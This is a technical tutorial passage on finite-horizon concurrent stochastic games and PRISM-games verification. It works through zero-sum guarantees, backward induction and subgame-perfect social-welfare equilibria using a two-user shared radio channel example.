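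The grouping restricts user 2's strategies. In the two-step tree drawn this way, user 2 moves at five nodes: two at the root, two more if both users waited, and one in s₁. With two actions at each node, user 2 would have 2⁵ = 32 pure strategies if it could tell them apart. The information sets reduce the five nodes to three decisions, which leaves 2³ = 8.

Nodes in an information set differ only in choices made during the current step. After the step, every player observes the joint action and the new state, so uncertainty about the other players' moves never carries over into the next step. The tree with joint-action branches therefore needs no information sets.

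### Subgames

A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a given history. It starts in the last state of the history and runs for the remaining steps. It cannot start in the middle of a step, after user 1's choice and before user 2's, because that would separate two nodes that user 2 cannot tell apart. The two-step radio tree has six subgames with at least one step left, one for the root and one for each node at depth one. After (w, w), for instance, the subgame is a one-shot game in which both users have energy and one last chance to transmit.

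Past events can fix part of the payoffs in a subgame. In Rajasekaran and Vardi's games, each player wants to visit a goal state, and a player who has already visited one has a fixed payoff of 1 in the subgame. If user 1's message has not arrived after the first slot, every leaf of the subgame includes the delay of 1 from that slot.

A strategy for the whole game also contains a strategy for each subgame, which plays as the original would after the same history. If the strategy is a transducer, the subgame strategy is the same machine started in the memory state it reaches after reading the history. Rajasekaran and Vardi's transducers randomise their outputs but not their memory updates, so each history leads to exactly one memory state. If the updates were random too, a history would determine only a distribution over memory states, and other players might not know which one the machine was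 in.

A strategy has to cover histories that the player's own choices rule out. If user 1 always transmits in the first slot, its strategy still specifies what it would do in the second slot if it had waited. Main and Randour call two strategies outcome-equivalent if they produce the same distribution over plays against every opponent. They prove that two strategies in a turn-based game are outcome-equivalent exactly when they agree after every history consistent with one of them.

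In the two-step radio game, user 1 has eight pure strategies, since it makes one decision at the root and, at depth one, one in s₀ and one in s₂. The four that transmit immediately are outcome-equivalent, so user 1 has only five distinct ways to behave. Those four may still differ in whether they can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which must be a Nash equilibrium after every history.

### From strategies for the game to strategies for the tree

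A strategy for the full game prescribes a choice after every finite path, whatever its length or starting state, while a strategy for the tree does so only after histories that begin at the root and have fewer than k steps. Restricting a full-game strategy to those histories gives a strategy for the tree.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that this mapping is surjective but not injective. It is surjective because every tree strategy can be extended to a strategy for the full game by choosing any available action outside the tree. It is not injective because full-game strategies that differ only outside the tree map to the same tree strategy. For example, "never transmit" and "wait twice, then transmit" are different strategies for the radio game, but both become "wait, then wait" in the two-step tree.

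Since an objective with a horizon of k depends only on what happens up to step k, two strategies with the same restriction give the same expected payoffs from the root. Any guarantee or profitable deviation in the full game therefore has a counterpart in the tree, and vice versa, so an analyst can study the finite tree instead of the infinite game.

One could treat the whole tree as a one-shot game in which each player's action is a complete strategy. In the two-step radio game, each player has 8 pure strategies, so the payoff table would have 8 · 8 = 64 entries. Because the number of pure strategies grows exponentially with the number of decisions, solvers work through the tree one step at a time instead.

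### How fast the tree grows

If every node that is not a leaf has b successors, a tree of depth k has bᵏ leaves. Yan and colleagues give a worst-case count for two agents with action sets A₁ and A₂ and sets of agent states S₁ and S₂. Any joint action may lead to any combination of agent states, so b = |A₁| · |A₂| · |S₁| · |S₂|, and the number of nodes that are not leaves is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵏ⁻¹ = (bᵏ − 1) / (b − 1)

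The radio game's tree grows much more slowly, because each user can transmit only once and most branches soon run out of choices. After k steps the tree has k² + 3k + 1 leaves, which is 11 for two steps and 131 for ten. If both users received a new message and new energy after every slot, each node would have five successors: nobody transmits, user 1 succeeds alone, user 2 succeeds alone, both succeed, or both fail. The ten-step tree would then have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 leaves.

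Many of these nodes have the same state and the same number of steps left, and therefore the same actions, probabilities and future rewards below them. If we merge such nodes, at most |S| remain at each depth. Starting from one state, this gives at most 1 + k · |S| nodes in total, which grows linearly with the horizon k.

In the two-step radio game, the 17 nodes reduce to 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 pairs. With ten steps, 561 nodes reduce to 51 pairs. The version with new messages and energy has over 12 million nodes in its tree, but it also has only 51 pairs if its state records the result of the last slot. The merged structure is a graph rather than a tree because several branches can lead to the same pair, but it has no cycles. The loop from s₀ to itself becomes a chain from "s₀ with two steps left" to "s₀ with one step left" and so on.

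Yan and colleagues use this kind of graph to keep their computations manageable. Their prototype lets players observe only the current state and the time. In one case study, two vehicles compete for two parking spaces on a five-by-four grid. The model has 258 states for a horizon of six steps and 386 for eight.

### When merging is harmless

Merging nodes does not change the payoffs if the rewards a player can still collect depend only on the current state and the number of steps left. Accumulated rewards meet this condition if the computation adds each reward at the step where it occurs, rather than as a total at the leaf. The four leaves in s₃ can then share a node despite their different delays, because past delay adds the same constant to every outcome that can still follow and so does not affect which choice is best.

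Reaching a target needs more care because the current state may not show whether play has already visited it. Suppose user 2 wants its message to be the first to arrive, with no tie, so that its target is s₂. Play can get to s₃ through s₂ or through s₁, and we can't tell which from s₃ alone. The modeller can add a bit to the state to record whether play has visited s₂. PRISM-games uses one bit of memory in a similar way when it computes equilibria. The bit records that one player's objective has been settled, after which both players follow a strategy that is best for the other player.

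Merging also restricts the players, because they must make the same choice after all histories that lead to the same pair. This has no effect in the two-step radio game, where the five nodes at depth one are in different states and merging joins only leaves, where nobody has a decision to make. With a third step, two nodes at depth two are in s₁, one where user 1 transmitted in the first slot and one where it did so in the second. In the full tree, user 2 can respond differently in each and has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies. After merging, it has 2⁵ = 32 and can no longer use the strategy "let one slot pass, then transmit".

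When a player's opponents use only state and time, the player faces an MDP over the merged state-time pairs, and some best reply also depends only on state and time. An equilibrium of the merged graph is therefore still an equilibrium in the tree, even against deviations that use the full history.

The reverse does not hold, because the tree may have other equilibria in which players reward or punish one another for how they reached a state. Gutierrez and colleagues use a three-player game without chance to show that merging can remove every equilibrium when players cannot randomise. To keep finite-memory strategies and still merge nodes, one can add each player's memory state to the pair, but the number of memory combinations is then the product of the sizes of all the players' machines.

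## Zero-sum objectives: what a coalition can guarantee

If user 2 cares only about blocking user 1's message, the users have opposed objectives and the game is zero-sum. User 1 then wants to know the highest probability of success it can guarantee, whatever user 2 does. An engineer who does not know what user 2 wants and prefers to assume the worst would want the same number. If the number of steps is limited, a computer can find this probability exactly by working backward through the merged game tree.

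### Writing guarantees in rPATL

PRISM-games users write such questions in rPATL (probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards). According to Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023), the logic originated in work on turn-based games, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues adapted it to concurrent games in 2018. For a coalition C, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means "C can ensure that".

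| formula | meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥p[ψ] | C can ensure that ψ holds with probability at least p |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=?[ψ] | the highest probability of ψ that C can ensure |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Rʳ≤x[ρ] | C can ensure that the expected reward ρ, counted with reward structure r, is at most x |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Rʳmin=?[ρ] | the lowest expected reward that C can ensure |

The condition ψ is a property of paths. The most useful one with a step limit is the bounded until, φ₁ U≤k φ₂, which holds if play reaches a state satisfying φ₂ within k steps and every earlier state satisfies φ₁. If there is no condition on the earlier states, the shorthand is F≤k φ₂. For ρ, the user can write C≤k for the reward accumulated over k steps, or I=k for the reward at step k.

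Kwiatkowska and colleagues write the robot objective from the previous section as follows, with a second robot moving across the same grid:

⟨⟨rbt₁⟩⟩Pmax=?[¬crash U≤10 goal₁]

This is the highest probability with which robot 1 can guarantee reaching its goal within ten steps without crashing first, no matter how robot 2 behaves. The corresponding query for the radio channel is ⟨⟨usr₁⟩⟩Pmax=?[F≤2 sent₁].

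Formally, a state satisfies ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥p[ψ] if C has a strategy such that, for every strategy of the remaining players, ψ holds with probability at least p. C must therefore choose a single strategy that works against every strategy the other players might use, although it can react to their earlier moves.

Since a formula with a threshold is either true or false in each state, it can also serve as the target inside another formula. For example, an engineer could compute the probability with which robot 1 can reach, within five steps, a position from which it can ensure safe arrival with probability at least 0.9. The model checker solves the inner formula first, labels the states that satisfy it, and then treats that label like any other.

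### Reducing n players to two

To check a zero-sum formula, PRISM-games first builds a two-player coalition game in which player 1 represents C and player 2 represents everyone else. The states, transition probabilities and rewards stay the same, but each player's action is now a tuple with one action for each original player it represents. If user 1 shares the channel with users 2 and 3, and all three have energy left, player 2 has four actions: both transmit, only user 2 does, only user 3 does, or neither does. The reduction therefore gives a simpler kind of game to solve, with the same number of joint actions.

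A guarantee against perfectly coordinated opponents also holds if they coordinate badly, so merging them into one player is cautious. Merging the members of C, however, can overestimate what they can guarantee, because the real agents may lack the shared source of randomness their joint strategy requires.

### Determinacy and the value of a state

In the two-player game, player 1 maximises the expected value of an objective X and player 2 minimises it. Write E(X) for the expected value from state s when the players use σ₁ and σ₂. The game is determined if, for every state s,

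sup over σ₁ of inf over σ₂ of E(X) = inf over σ₂ of sup over σ₁ of E(X)

Here "sup" and "inf" are the least upper bound and greatest lower bound, which are the maximum and minimum whenever some strategy attains them. The left side is the most player 1 can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest value to which player 2 can limit player 1.

The left side never exceeds the right. If player 1 has a strategy that guarantees E(X) is at least a, and player 2 has one that guarantees it is at most b, then E(X) lies between a and b when they use these strategies against each other, so a ≤ b. When the two sides are equal, that number is the value of the state. It is unique even if the players have several optimal strategies.

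*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen, 2015) briefly explains why games with a step limit have a value. Each player has only finitely many pure strategies, so the game can be written as a single matrix game, and the minimax theorem applies. For two radio slots, this matrix is the 64-entry table from the previous section. The same argument shows that both players have optimal strategies. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) describes a game without a step limit in which one player has no optimal strategy.

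Determinacy depends on treating each coalition as a single player. In the sliding-door game of Brice and colleagues, two robots who randomise separately can guarantee a success probability of only 1/3. But no fixed strategy of the opponent limits them to 1/3. If the robots know the opponent's probabilities, they can both push towards the side that is more likely to be open. They then succeed with probability at least 1/2 at each attempt and never break the object, so they eventually succeed with probability 1. The two sides of the equation are therefore 1/3 and 1, so the game has no value. If the robots share a coin, both sides are 1.

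For the coalition games that PRISM-games solves, determinacy means that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Pmax=?[ψ] equals the lowest probability to which the other players can limit ψ. The tool uses this to check upper bounds. For example, to decide whether C can keep the probability of a crash below 0.01, it solves the game in which the other players maximize that probability and compares the value with 0.01.

### Working backward from the step limit

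The solver computes values one step at a time, starting from the end. For a bounded until φ₁ U≤k φ₂, let Vₙ(s) be the value of state s with n steps left. With no steps left, V₀(s) is 1 if s satisfies φ₂ and 0 otherwise. For n ≥ 1 there are three cases:

- If s satisfies φ₂, then Vₙ(s) = 1, because the objective is already met.
- If s satisfies neither φ₁ nor φ₂, then Vₙ(s) = 0. In the robot example, these are the states where the robots have crashed.
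- Otherwise, Vₙ(s) is the value of a matrix game with a row for each action a of player 1 and a column for each action b of player 2. Its entries are

z(a, b) = Σₛ′ δ(s, (a, b))(s′) · Vₙ₋₁(s′)

Each entry is the expected value of the next state if the players choose a and b now. If the values with n − 1 steps left are correct, Player 1 can guarantee at least the value of the matrix by playing the optimal mixture now and an optimal strategy from whichever state comes next. Player 2 can hold Player 1 to at most that value in the same way, so the value of the matrix is the correct value with n steps left.

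Accumulated rewards need only small changes. The base case is V₀(s) = 0 for every state, and each entry also includes the reward earned in the current step:

z(a, b) = r_A(s, (a, b)) + r_S(s) + Σₛ′ δ(s, (a, b))(s′) · Vₙ₋₁(s′)

For the reward at step k, the solver starts with V₀(s) = r_S(s) and adds nothing on the way back.

The solver finds the value of each matrix with the linear program for matrix games. If only one player has a choice in s, the matrix has a single row or column, and its value is the largest entry if that player maximises or the smallest if that player minimises. The computation solves at most k · |S| matrix games, so for a given game the work grows in proportion to the horizon.

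### User 1 against a hostile user 2

In the radio game, user 1 maximises the probability of F≤2 sent₁ and user 2 minimises it. With no steps left, s₁ and s₃ have value 1, because user 1's message has arrived there, and the other states have value 0. With one step left, the matrix in s₀ is:

| | user 2 transmits | user 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **user 1 transmits** | q | 1 |
| **user 1 waits** | 0 | 0 |

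User 1 should transmit, since waiting means certain failure. User 2 should transmit as well, to cause a collision. The value is therefore q, the probability that a message survives a collision. In s₂, user 2 has no energy left, so user 1 can transmit undisturbed and the value is 1. In s₄, the value is 0.

These numbers give the matrix in s₀ with two steps left:

| | user 2 transmits | user 2 waits |
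|---|---|---|
| **user 1 transmits** | q | 1 |
| **user 1 waits** | 1 | q |

If user 1 waits while user 2 transmits, play moves to s₂, where user 1 is sure to succeed. If both wait, play stays in s₀ with one step left, which is worth q. User 1 therefore wants the two choices to differ, and user 2 wants them to match.

Let x be the probability that user 1 transmits. With q = 1/2, the linear program is to maximise v subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and

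x/2 + (1 − x) ≥ v (user 2 transmits)
x + (1 − x)/2 ≥ v (user 2 waits)

Adding the two constraints gives 3/2 ≥ 2v, so v cannot exceed 3/4, and x = 1/2 attains this bound. For general q the value is (1 + q)/2. So user 1 can ensure that its message arrives with probability 3/4, and user 2 can prevent a higher probability by also transmitting with probability 1/2.

Continuing backward, we find that with k slots left, the value of s₀ is 1 − (1 − q)/k and both users transmit with probability 1/k.

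| slots left | value for q = 1/2 | probability of transmitting in s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 7/8 | 1/4 |

User 1's strategy is equivalent to picking one of the k slots uniformly at random. User 2 can transmit only once, so it transmits in the same slot with probability at most 1/k, and a collision then destroys the message with probability 1 − q.

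The best strategy also depends on how the modeller measures success. Suppose user 1 instead minimises its expected delay, which counts the slots that begin before its message has arrived, while user 2 maximises it. With two slots left and q = 1/2, the matrix in s₀ is:

| | user 2 transmits | user 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **user 1 transmits** | 3/2 | 1 |
| **user 1 waits** | 2 | 2 |

User 1 now does best to transmit at once, without randomising, which guarantees an expected delay of at most 3/2. Waiting avoids some collisions, but a message that arrives in the second slot has a delay of 2, the same as one that never arrives. With four slots, a failed transmission can lead to a longer delay. The optimal strategy then transmits in the first slot with probability only 2/5, and the value is 2.2.

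### Reading off the strategy

If the solver stores the optimal probabilities from each linear program, for every state and every number of steps left, the stored table is an optimal strategy for the coalition. The dual programs give an optimal strategy for its opponents. In the two-slot radio game, user 1's optimal strategy is to toss a fair coin in the first slot to decide whether to transmit. If it waits, it transmits in the second slot whatever user 2 has done.

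Without the coin, user 1 could guarantee only 1/2, because user 2 would transmit in the same slot whether user 1 always chose the first or always chose the second.

User 1 must also keep track of time. Suppose it transmitted with the same probability p in both slots when in s₀, and always transmitted in s₂. If user 2 transmits in the first slot, user 1 succeeds with probability 1 − p/2. If user 2 waits and then transmits, user 1 succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) · p/2. The smaller of these two probabilities is largest when they are equal, at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. User 1 is then guaranteed a success probability of about 0.71, which is less than the 0.75 it gets by transmitting with probability 1/2 in the first slot and 1 in the second.

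Kwiatkowska and colleagues found a similar strategy in a larger model of slotted ALOHA, a protocol for sharing a radio channel. One user tries to send a packet before a deadline while two others cooperate to stop it. A user whose packet fails waits a random number of slots before retrying. Under the optimal strategy, the first user initially randomises when it sends, to avoid collisions, then sends with certainty once the others have sent their packets or the deadline is close.

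### Moving in turns changes the value

If user 1 moves first in each of the two slots of a turn-based model, user 2 can cause a collision when user 1 transmits and save its energy for the last slot when user 1 waits, so the value falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If user 1 moves second, it can transmit when user 2 has waited and wait when user 2 has transmitted, so the value rises to 1.

| order of moves in each slot | probability user 1 can guarantee |
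|---|---|
| user 1 first | 1/2 |
| both at once | 3/4 |
| user 2 first | 1 |

In the turn-based versions, the solver needs no linear program. As Parker explains, it takes a maximum in one player's states and a minimum in the other's, and the optimal strategies are deterministic. If a modeller uses a turn-based version for simultaneous moves, the answer is too low or too high, depending on who moves first. The correct answer lies between these two, because seeing the opponent's move never makes a player worse off in a zero-sum game.

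In some applications the bracket is too wide to be useful. Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled an intrusion detection system that deploys one detection library in each round while an attacker chooses an attack. Each library detects only certain attacks, so an attacker who moved second would choose one that the deployed library misses. Their radio jamming model has the same problem, since a jammer who saw which channel the user picked would jam it.

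The difference was smaller in their model of two investors and a market that can bar them from investing. Investors who cash in during the same month earn less. Over three months, the first investor can ensure an expected profit of 3.75 if the investors decide in turn, and about 4.33 if everyone decides at once. In the concurrent game, the first investor invests in the first month with probability about 0.49, and the second investor cannot be sure of choosing the same month.

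With a single investor, however, deciding at the same time as the market brought no gain. The market has the same information as the investor, so it can work out when investing is optimal without seeing the decision. The two-slot delay in the radio game is similar. Transmitting immediately is user 1's best choice even if user 2 knows about it in advance, so the value is 3/2 in any order of moves.

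### When to assume the worst

Security engineers need guarantees that hold against every opponent, since an attacker may well do the most damaging thing possible. Parker also mentions distributed consensus, where honest participants must reach agreement despite malicious ones, and robust verification, where the opponent represents what the modeller does not know about the system. Safety requirements often have the same form. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a requirement that a vehicle's control software can stop the vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99, whatever other road users do.

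The guarantee covers everything the opponent can do in the model, but nothing beyond it. In the radio game, user 1's guarantee of 3/4 assumes that user 2 has energy for only one transmission. A jammer with energy for two could transmit in both slots and hold user 1 to 1/2, so the guarantee may not hold if an engineer underestimates the jammer's battery.

When the other players have their own goals, their actual behavior can be far from the worst case. In the robot example, the zero-sum analysis treats robot 2 as if its only aim were to stop robot 1 from arriving safely. Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed that, under this assumption and with no deadline, robot 1 can guarantee a safe arrival with probability about 0.91 on a five-by-five grid and 0.96 on a 20-by-20 grid. But robot 2 has its own destination and gains nothing from a crash. If both robots pursue their own goals, there is an equilibrium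 in which each arrives safely with probability 1.

A strategy designed for the worst case can also do harm when the opponent is not hostile. Suppose user 2 waits in the first slot and sends its message in the second. If user 1 transmits in the first slot, both messages are sure to arrive. But the optimal strategy against a hostile user 2 waits in the first slot with probability 1/2, and if user 1 waits, the two users collide in the second slot. Under this strategy, each message arrives with probability only 3/4.

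## Nonzero-sum objectives: equilibria computed backward through the tree

If each user wants only to deliver its own message, user 1 can transmit in the first slot and user 2 in the second. Each message then arrives with probability 1, compared with the 3/4 that each user can guarantee against a hostile opponent. Neither user could do better by changing its strategy, so this plan is an equilibrium.

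In other equilibria, user 2 goes first, or both users toss coins and each succeeds with probability 3/4. A state therefore no longer has a single value. The payoffs also depend on both users keeping to the plan. If user 2 instead blocks user 1 by also transmitting in the first slot, user 1's chance of success drops from 1 to 1/2.

A player's zero-sum value is still a lower bound on its equilibrium payoff, because a player who received less could do better by switching to its optimal zero-sum strategy. In the two-slot game, no equilibrium gives either user less than 3/4.

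### Guarantees and equilibria in logical form

A zero-sum formula requires one strategy that works against every strategy of the other players. Kwiatkowska and colleagues added formulas for two coalitions with separate objectives X₁ and X₂. Such a formula is true in a state if

there is an equilibrium (σ₁, σ₂) of the required kind such that E(X₁) + E(X₂) ≥ x.

This condition does not cover every strategy the opponent might use. Alternative strategies matter only for testing whether (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium, where one player's strategy changes while the other's stays fixed.

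The two strategies also have to come from the same equilibrium. Suppose two engineers program the radios separately, and each picks the equilibrium in which their own radio goes first. The radios then collide in the first slot, and each message arrives with probability 1/2. If each engineer lets the other radio go first, the radios collide in the second slot, with the same result. An equilibrium is therefore most useful to someone, such as the designer of a communication protocol, who can recommend strategies to all the agents at once and wants no agent to gain by departing from them.

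### Subgame-perfect equilibria

Write σ₋ᵢ[σᵢ′] for the profile σ after player i alone has switched to the strategy σᵢ′. The profile σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if, for every history h, every player i and every alternative σᵢ′,

E(Xᵢ) from h under σ ≥ E(Xᵢ) from h under σ₋ᵢ[σᵢ′].

A Nash equilibrium has to meet this condition only at the start of the game. Suppose user 1 plans to transmit in the first slot, and user 2 plans to wait and then transmit, but to stay silent if user 1 has also waited. Both messages are sure to arrive, so neither user can gain and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is not subgame-perfect, because after (w, w) user 2 has one slot left and could raise its chance of success from 0 to at least 1/2 by transmitting. This flaw would matter if a fault that the model leaves out made user 1's radio miss the first slot.

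Kwiatkowska and colleagues restrict their analysis to subgame-perfect equilibria because backward induction produces them. The restriction also matches their definition of optimal zero-sum strategies, which must attain the value in every state. Another reason to prefer these equilibria, given by Rajasekaran and Vardi, is that subgame perfection is easier to check for a proposed strategy profile than Nash equilibrium, even though it is the stricter condition.

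### Social welfare, social cost and the rPATL operator

A social-welfare equilibrium is one with the largest sum of expected payoffs among all equilibria. Several equilibria may share this largest sum and divide it differently, but the sum is unique, so a formula can refer to it without ambiguity. If the players are minimizing costs, such as delays or probabilities of failure, the counterpart is a social-cost equilibrium, which has the smallest sum among the profiles in which no player can lower its own cost by changing strategy alone.

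The operator names two coalitions, C and C′, which together contain all the players.

| formula | meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥x(P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]) | in a subgame-perfect social-welfare equilibrium, the probabilities of ψ₁ and ψ₂ add up to at least x |
| ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max=?(P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]) | the sum of the probabilities in such an equilibrium |
| ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩min≤x(Rʳ[ρ₁] + Rʳ′[ρ₂]) | in a subgame-perfect social-cost equilibrium, the expected costs add up to at most x |
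| ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩min=?(Rʳ[ρ₁] + Rʳ′[ρ₂]) | the sum of the costs in such an equilibrium |

For the radio channel, the formula ⟨⟨usr₁:usr₂⟩⟩max≥2(P[F≤2 sent₁] + P[F≤2 sent₂]) is true in s₀. Since neither probability can exceed 1, a sum of 2 means that both messages are sure to arrive. A smaller bound constrains the individual probabilities less. For instance, a sum of 1 could mean 1/2 for each user, or 1 for one and 0 for the other.

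The two objectives need not have the same form. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, robot 1 only has to reach its goal eventually, while robot 2 has to reach its own within ten steps and without crashing.

To find a social-cost equilibrium, the software negates all payoffs, finds a social-welfare equilibrium and negates the result. The outcome can differ from every equilibrium of the original game. If the numbers in the stag-hunt table were costs, player 1 would hold back and both members of the coalition would cooperate, at a cost of 2 to player 1 and 0 to the coalition. This profile is not an equilibrium when the same numbers are payoffs, because player 1 could raise its payoff from 2 to 6 by cooperating.

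For probabilities, the welfare and cost versions are interchangeable. Maximising the chance that a message arrives is the same as minimising the chance that it doesn't, so a welfare sum of at least x corresponds to a cost sum of at most 2 − x.

### A bimatrix game at each state

The algorithm has the same outline as in the zero-sum case, but it stores a pair of numbers for each state and solves bimatrix games instead of matrix games. Suppose player 1 wants to reach a target set T₁ within k steps, and player 2 wants to reach T₂ within k steps. Write Vₙ(s) = (Vₙ¹(s), Vₙ²(s)) for the payoffs from state s with n steps left. With no steps left, each player's number is 1 if s is in its target set and 0 otherwise. For n ≥ 1 the cases are:

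- If s is in both target sets, then Vₙ(s) = (1, 1).
- If s is only in T₁, player 1's number is 1. Player 2's number is the highest probability of reaching T₂ within n steps when both players cooperate to reach it. The case where s is only in T₂ is symmetric.
- Otherwise, the algorithm builds a bimatrix game in which the payoffs to player i for the actions a and b are

zᵢ(a, b) = Σₛ′ δ(s, (a, b))(s′) · Vₙ₋₁ⁱ(s′)

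It finds all equilibria of this stage game and stores the payoffs of one with the largest sum as Vₙ(s).

The result is subgame-perfect by induction on the number of steps left. Suppose the stored strategies form an equilibrium from every state with n − 1 steps left. A player who deviates now, and perhaps again later, can get at most the stored number from the next state on. Its total is therefore at most the stage-game payoff for its current action, and no action gives it a higher payoff than the stage equilibrium does. This holds for any choice of stage equilibria. Every stage game has at least one by Nash's theorem, so a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists when there is a step limit.

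The choice affects the payoffs because the stored pair becomes part of the stage games one step earlier. The next section covers whether choosing the largest sum at every stage also gives the largest sum overall.

When one player's outcome can no longer change, the algorithm solves an MDP instead of bimatrix games, with both players acting as a single decision maker for the other player's objective. The player whose outcome is fixed cannot gain by deviating, and the other already gets the best payoff that any joint behaviour could produce, so the result is an equilibrium with the largest possible sum of payoffs.

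In the radio game, the settled user has no energy left and cannot affect the other. Suppose instead that user 1 has one message but enough energy for two transmissions. After sending its message, it could still transmit and cause a collision. Its payoff stays at 1 whether it jams the channel or stays silent, so both choices are equally rational by its own objective. The algorithm has it stay silent because of the social-welfare rule, and user 2 is then certain to succeed.

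The switch also applies when a player can no longer succeed, for example because a robot that had to avoid crashing has crashed. For accumulated rewards, which can keep changing up to the step limit, the switch occurs only if one player's limit expires before the other's. If user 1's reward covers three slots and user 2's covers five, the last two slots form an MDP for user 2.

### Solving the radio game

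Let each user maximise the probability that its own message arrives within two slots, with q = 1/2. With one step left, the stage game in s₀ is as follows, with user 1's payoff first in each pair:

| | user 2 transmits | user 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **user 1 transmits** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| **user 1 waits** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each user does better by transmitting than by waiting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to transmit, with payoffs (1/2, 1/2). In s₁, user 1 has succeeded and user 2 can transmit undisturbed, so the payoffs are (1, 1). The payoffs are also (1, 1) in s₂, where the roles are reversed, and in s₃. In s₄ they are (0, 0).

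With two steps left, the stage game in s₀ is:

| | user 2 transmits | user 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **user 1 transmits** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| **user 1 waits** | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The users now have identical payoffs and do best when their choices differ. Either order of taking turns is an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 1). In the mixed equilibrium, each user transmits with probability 1/2. Against this strategy, user 1 gets 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4 by transmitting and 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4 by waiting, so it cannot gain by favouring either action. By symmetry, the payoffs are (3/4, 3/4).

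User 1's payoffs in this table are the same as in the zero-sum game with two slots, which is why the mixed equilibrium gives it exactly the amount it can guarantee. The algorithm discards this equilibrium, since its sum is 3/2 and taking turns gives 2. The higher sum comes with a weaker guarantee:

| user 1's strategy | payoff if user 2 does its part | payoff if user 2 is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| transmit in the first slot | 1 | 1/2 |
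| wait, then transmit | 1 | 1/2 |
| toss a coin in the first slot, and transmit in the second if it waited | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Kwiatkowska and colleagues analysed the same game without a deadline and also found two social-welfare equilibria, one for each order in which the users can take turns. The two-slot deadline does not leave either user worse off, because each needs only one slot.

### Finding all equilibria of a stage game

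The equations that define an equilibrium multiply one player's probabilities by the other's. Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid these products with the method of labelled polytopes. Every action of either player is a label. A player's strategy carries the labels of its own actions that it never uses and of the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is completely labelled if every action is a label of at least one of them. Each action is then either unused or a best response, so the completely labelled pairs are exactly the Nash equilibria.

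In the stage game with two steps left, the labels are t₁ and w₁ for user 1's actions and t₂ and w₂ for user 2's. They depend on each user's probability of transmitting:

| probability of transmitting | labels of user 1's strategy | labels of user 2's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | t₁, t₂ | t₁, t₂ |
| between 0 and 1/2 | t₂ | t₁ |
| 1/2 | t₂, w₂ | t₁, w₁ |
| between 1/2 and 1 | w₂ | w₁ |
| 1 | w₁, w₂ | w₁, w₂ |

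For example, if user 1 never transmits, its strategy has the label t₁ because user 1 doesn't use that action, and t₂ because user 2's best response is to transmit. The two users' strategies together have all four labels only at the three equilibria, where users 1 and 2 transmit with probabilities 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1/2 and 1/2.

For larger games, PRISM-games passes the labelling conditions to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a logical combination of constraints. The conditions are sets of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", so the solver doesn't need to handle products of unknowns. As Kwiatkowska and colleagues explained in their 2019 paper, the software uses the solver to find one equilibrium, adds constraints that exclude it, and repeats until no solution is left. It then compares the sums. In the 2020 version, ties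 go to the equilibrium that is best for player 1, then to the one that is best for player 2. If both players are indifferent, the choice is arbitrary, as is the choice between the two orders of taking turns.

### Competing to be first

Taking turns works because a user loses nothing by going second. Suppose instead that each user wants its message to be among the first to arrive, so that it counts as a success if both arrive in the same slot. With a limit of two slots, the query is

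⟨⟨usr₁:usr₂⟩⟩max=?(P[¬sent₂ U≤2 sent₁] + P[¬sent₁ U≤2 sent₂])

Once user 1's message arrives alone, user 2 has failed, so the payoffs in s₁ are (1, 0). In s₂ they are (0, 1). With one step left in s₀, both users transmit as before, for (1/2, 1/2). The stage game with two steps left is then:

| | user 2 transmits | user 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **user 1 transmits** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| **user 1 waits** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

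Transmitting is again better whatever the other user does, so both transmit at once and each succeeds with probability 1/2. Kwiatkowska and colleagues found the same equilibrium without a deadline, with a success probability of q for each user. For q = 1/2, every pair in the table adds up to 1, so one user can gain only if the other loses. The channel, energy limits and probabilities are unchanged, but under the new objectives the users cannot both gain by cooperating.

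### Sharing a delay

Delay gives an example of social cost. Each user minimises its own expected delay over three slots, again with q = 1/2. If both wait in the first slot, both transmit in the second, and each has an expected delay of 5/2. The costs in s₀ with three steps left are:

| | user 2 transmits | user 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **user 1 transmits** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **user 1 waits** | 2, 1 | 5/2, 5/2 |

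If user 1 transmits, user 2 has an expected delay of 2 whether it transmits too, risking a collision, or waits for the second slot. User 1's expected delay is 2 if user 2 transmits and 1 if it waits. There are infinitely many equilibria, because one user can transmit for certain while the other transmits with any probability. The total delay ranges from 3 to 4 across these equilibria, and the social-cost equilibria are the two in which one user waits, with costs (1, 2) and (2, 1).

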